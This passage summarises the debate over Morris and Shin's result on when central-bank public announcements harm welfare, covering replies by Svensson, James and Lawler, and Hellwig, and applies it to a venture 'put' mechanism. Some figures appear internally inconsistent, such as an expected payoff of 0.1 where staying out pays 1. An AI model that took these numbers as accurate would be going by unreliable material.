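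Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply, but noted that a public signal must have precision above (2w − 1)β to do more good than harm, and that this threshold is close to β when people care mostly about matching one another. They also gave an example in which private signals share a common error, as might happen under a mistaken conventional wisdom. A central bank can combine two sources, one of which contains the same error, or publish only the independent one. When the error enters the bank's source at full strength, the combined estimate is twice as precise as the independent source, but publishing it gives a loss of 0.389, compared with 0.347 for the independent source alone. At half strength, which Svensson considered the more sensible benchmark, publishing the combined estimate gives a loss of 0.2.

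The answer also depends on what else the central bank does and on what society values. James and Lawler (*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, 2007) found that Morris and Shin's warning becomes much stronger when the bank can also act on the economy directly. In the economy Hellwig studied, public announcements always raise welfare because they reduce price dispersion. Hellwig attributed the conflicting results to differences in how far people's use of information departs from what would be best for society.

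Morris and Shin's warning does not apply directly to the put. In their model, more precise public information always helps when people have no private information, and the designer of the put says nothing while people join, so there is no noisy announcement to overreact to. Their model also assumes that people would reach the best outcome if they knew the fundamental. This need not be true in the venture, but it is true if staying out pays 1 − A. People who know that the venture is good then all join and get 1.5 each, the best they can do, and people who know that it is bad all stay out and get 1. At a belief of 0.3 that the venture is good, the put keeps them in without their learning whether it is, for an expected payoff of 0.1.
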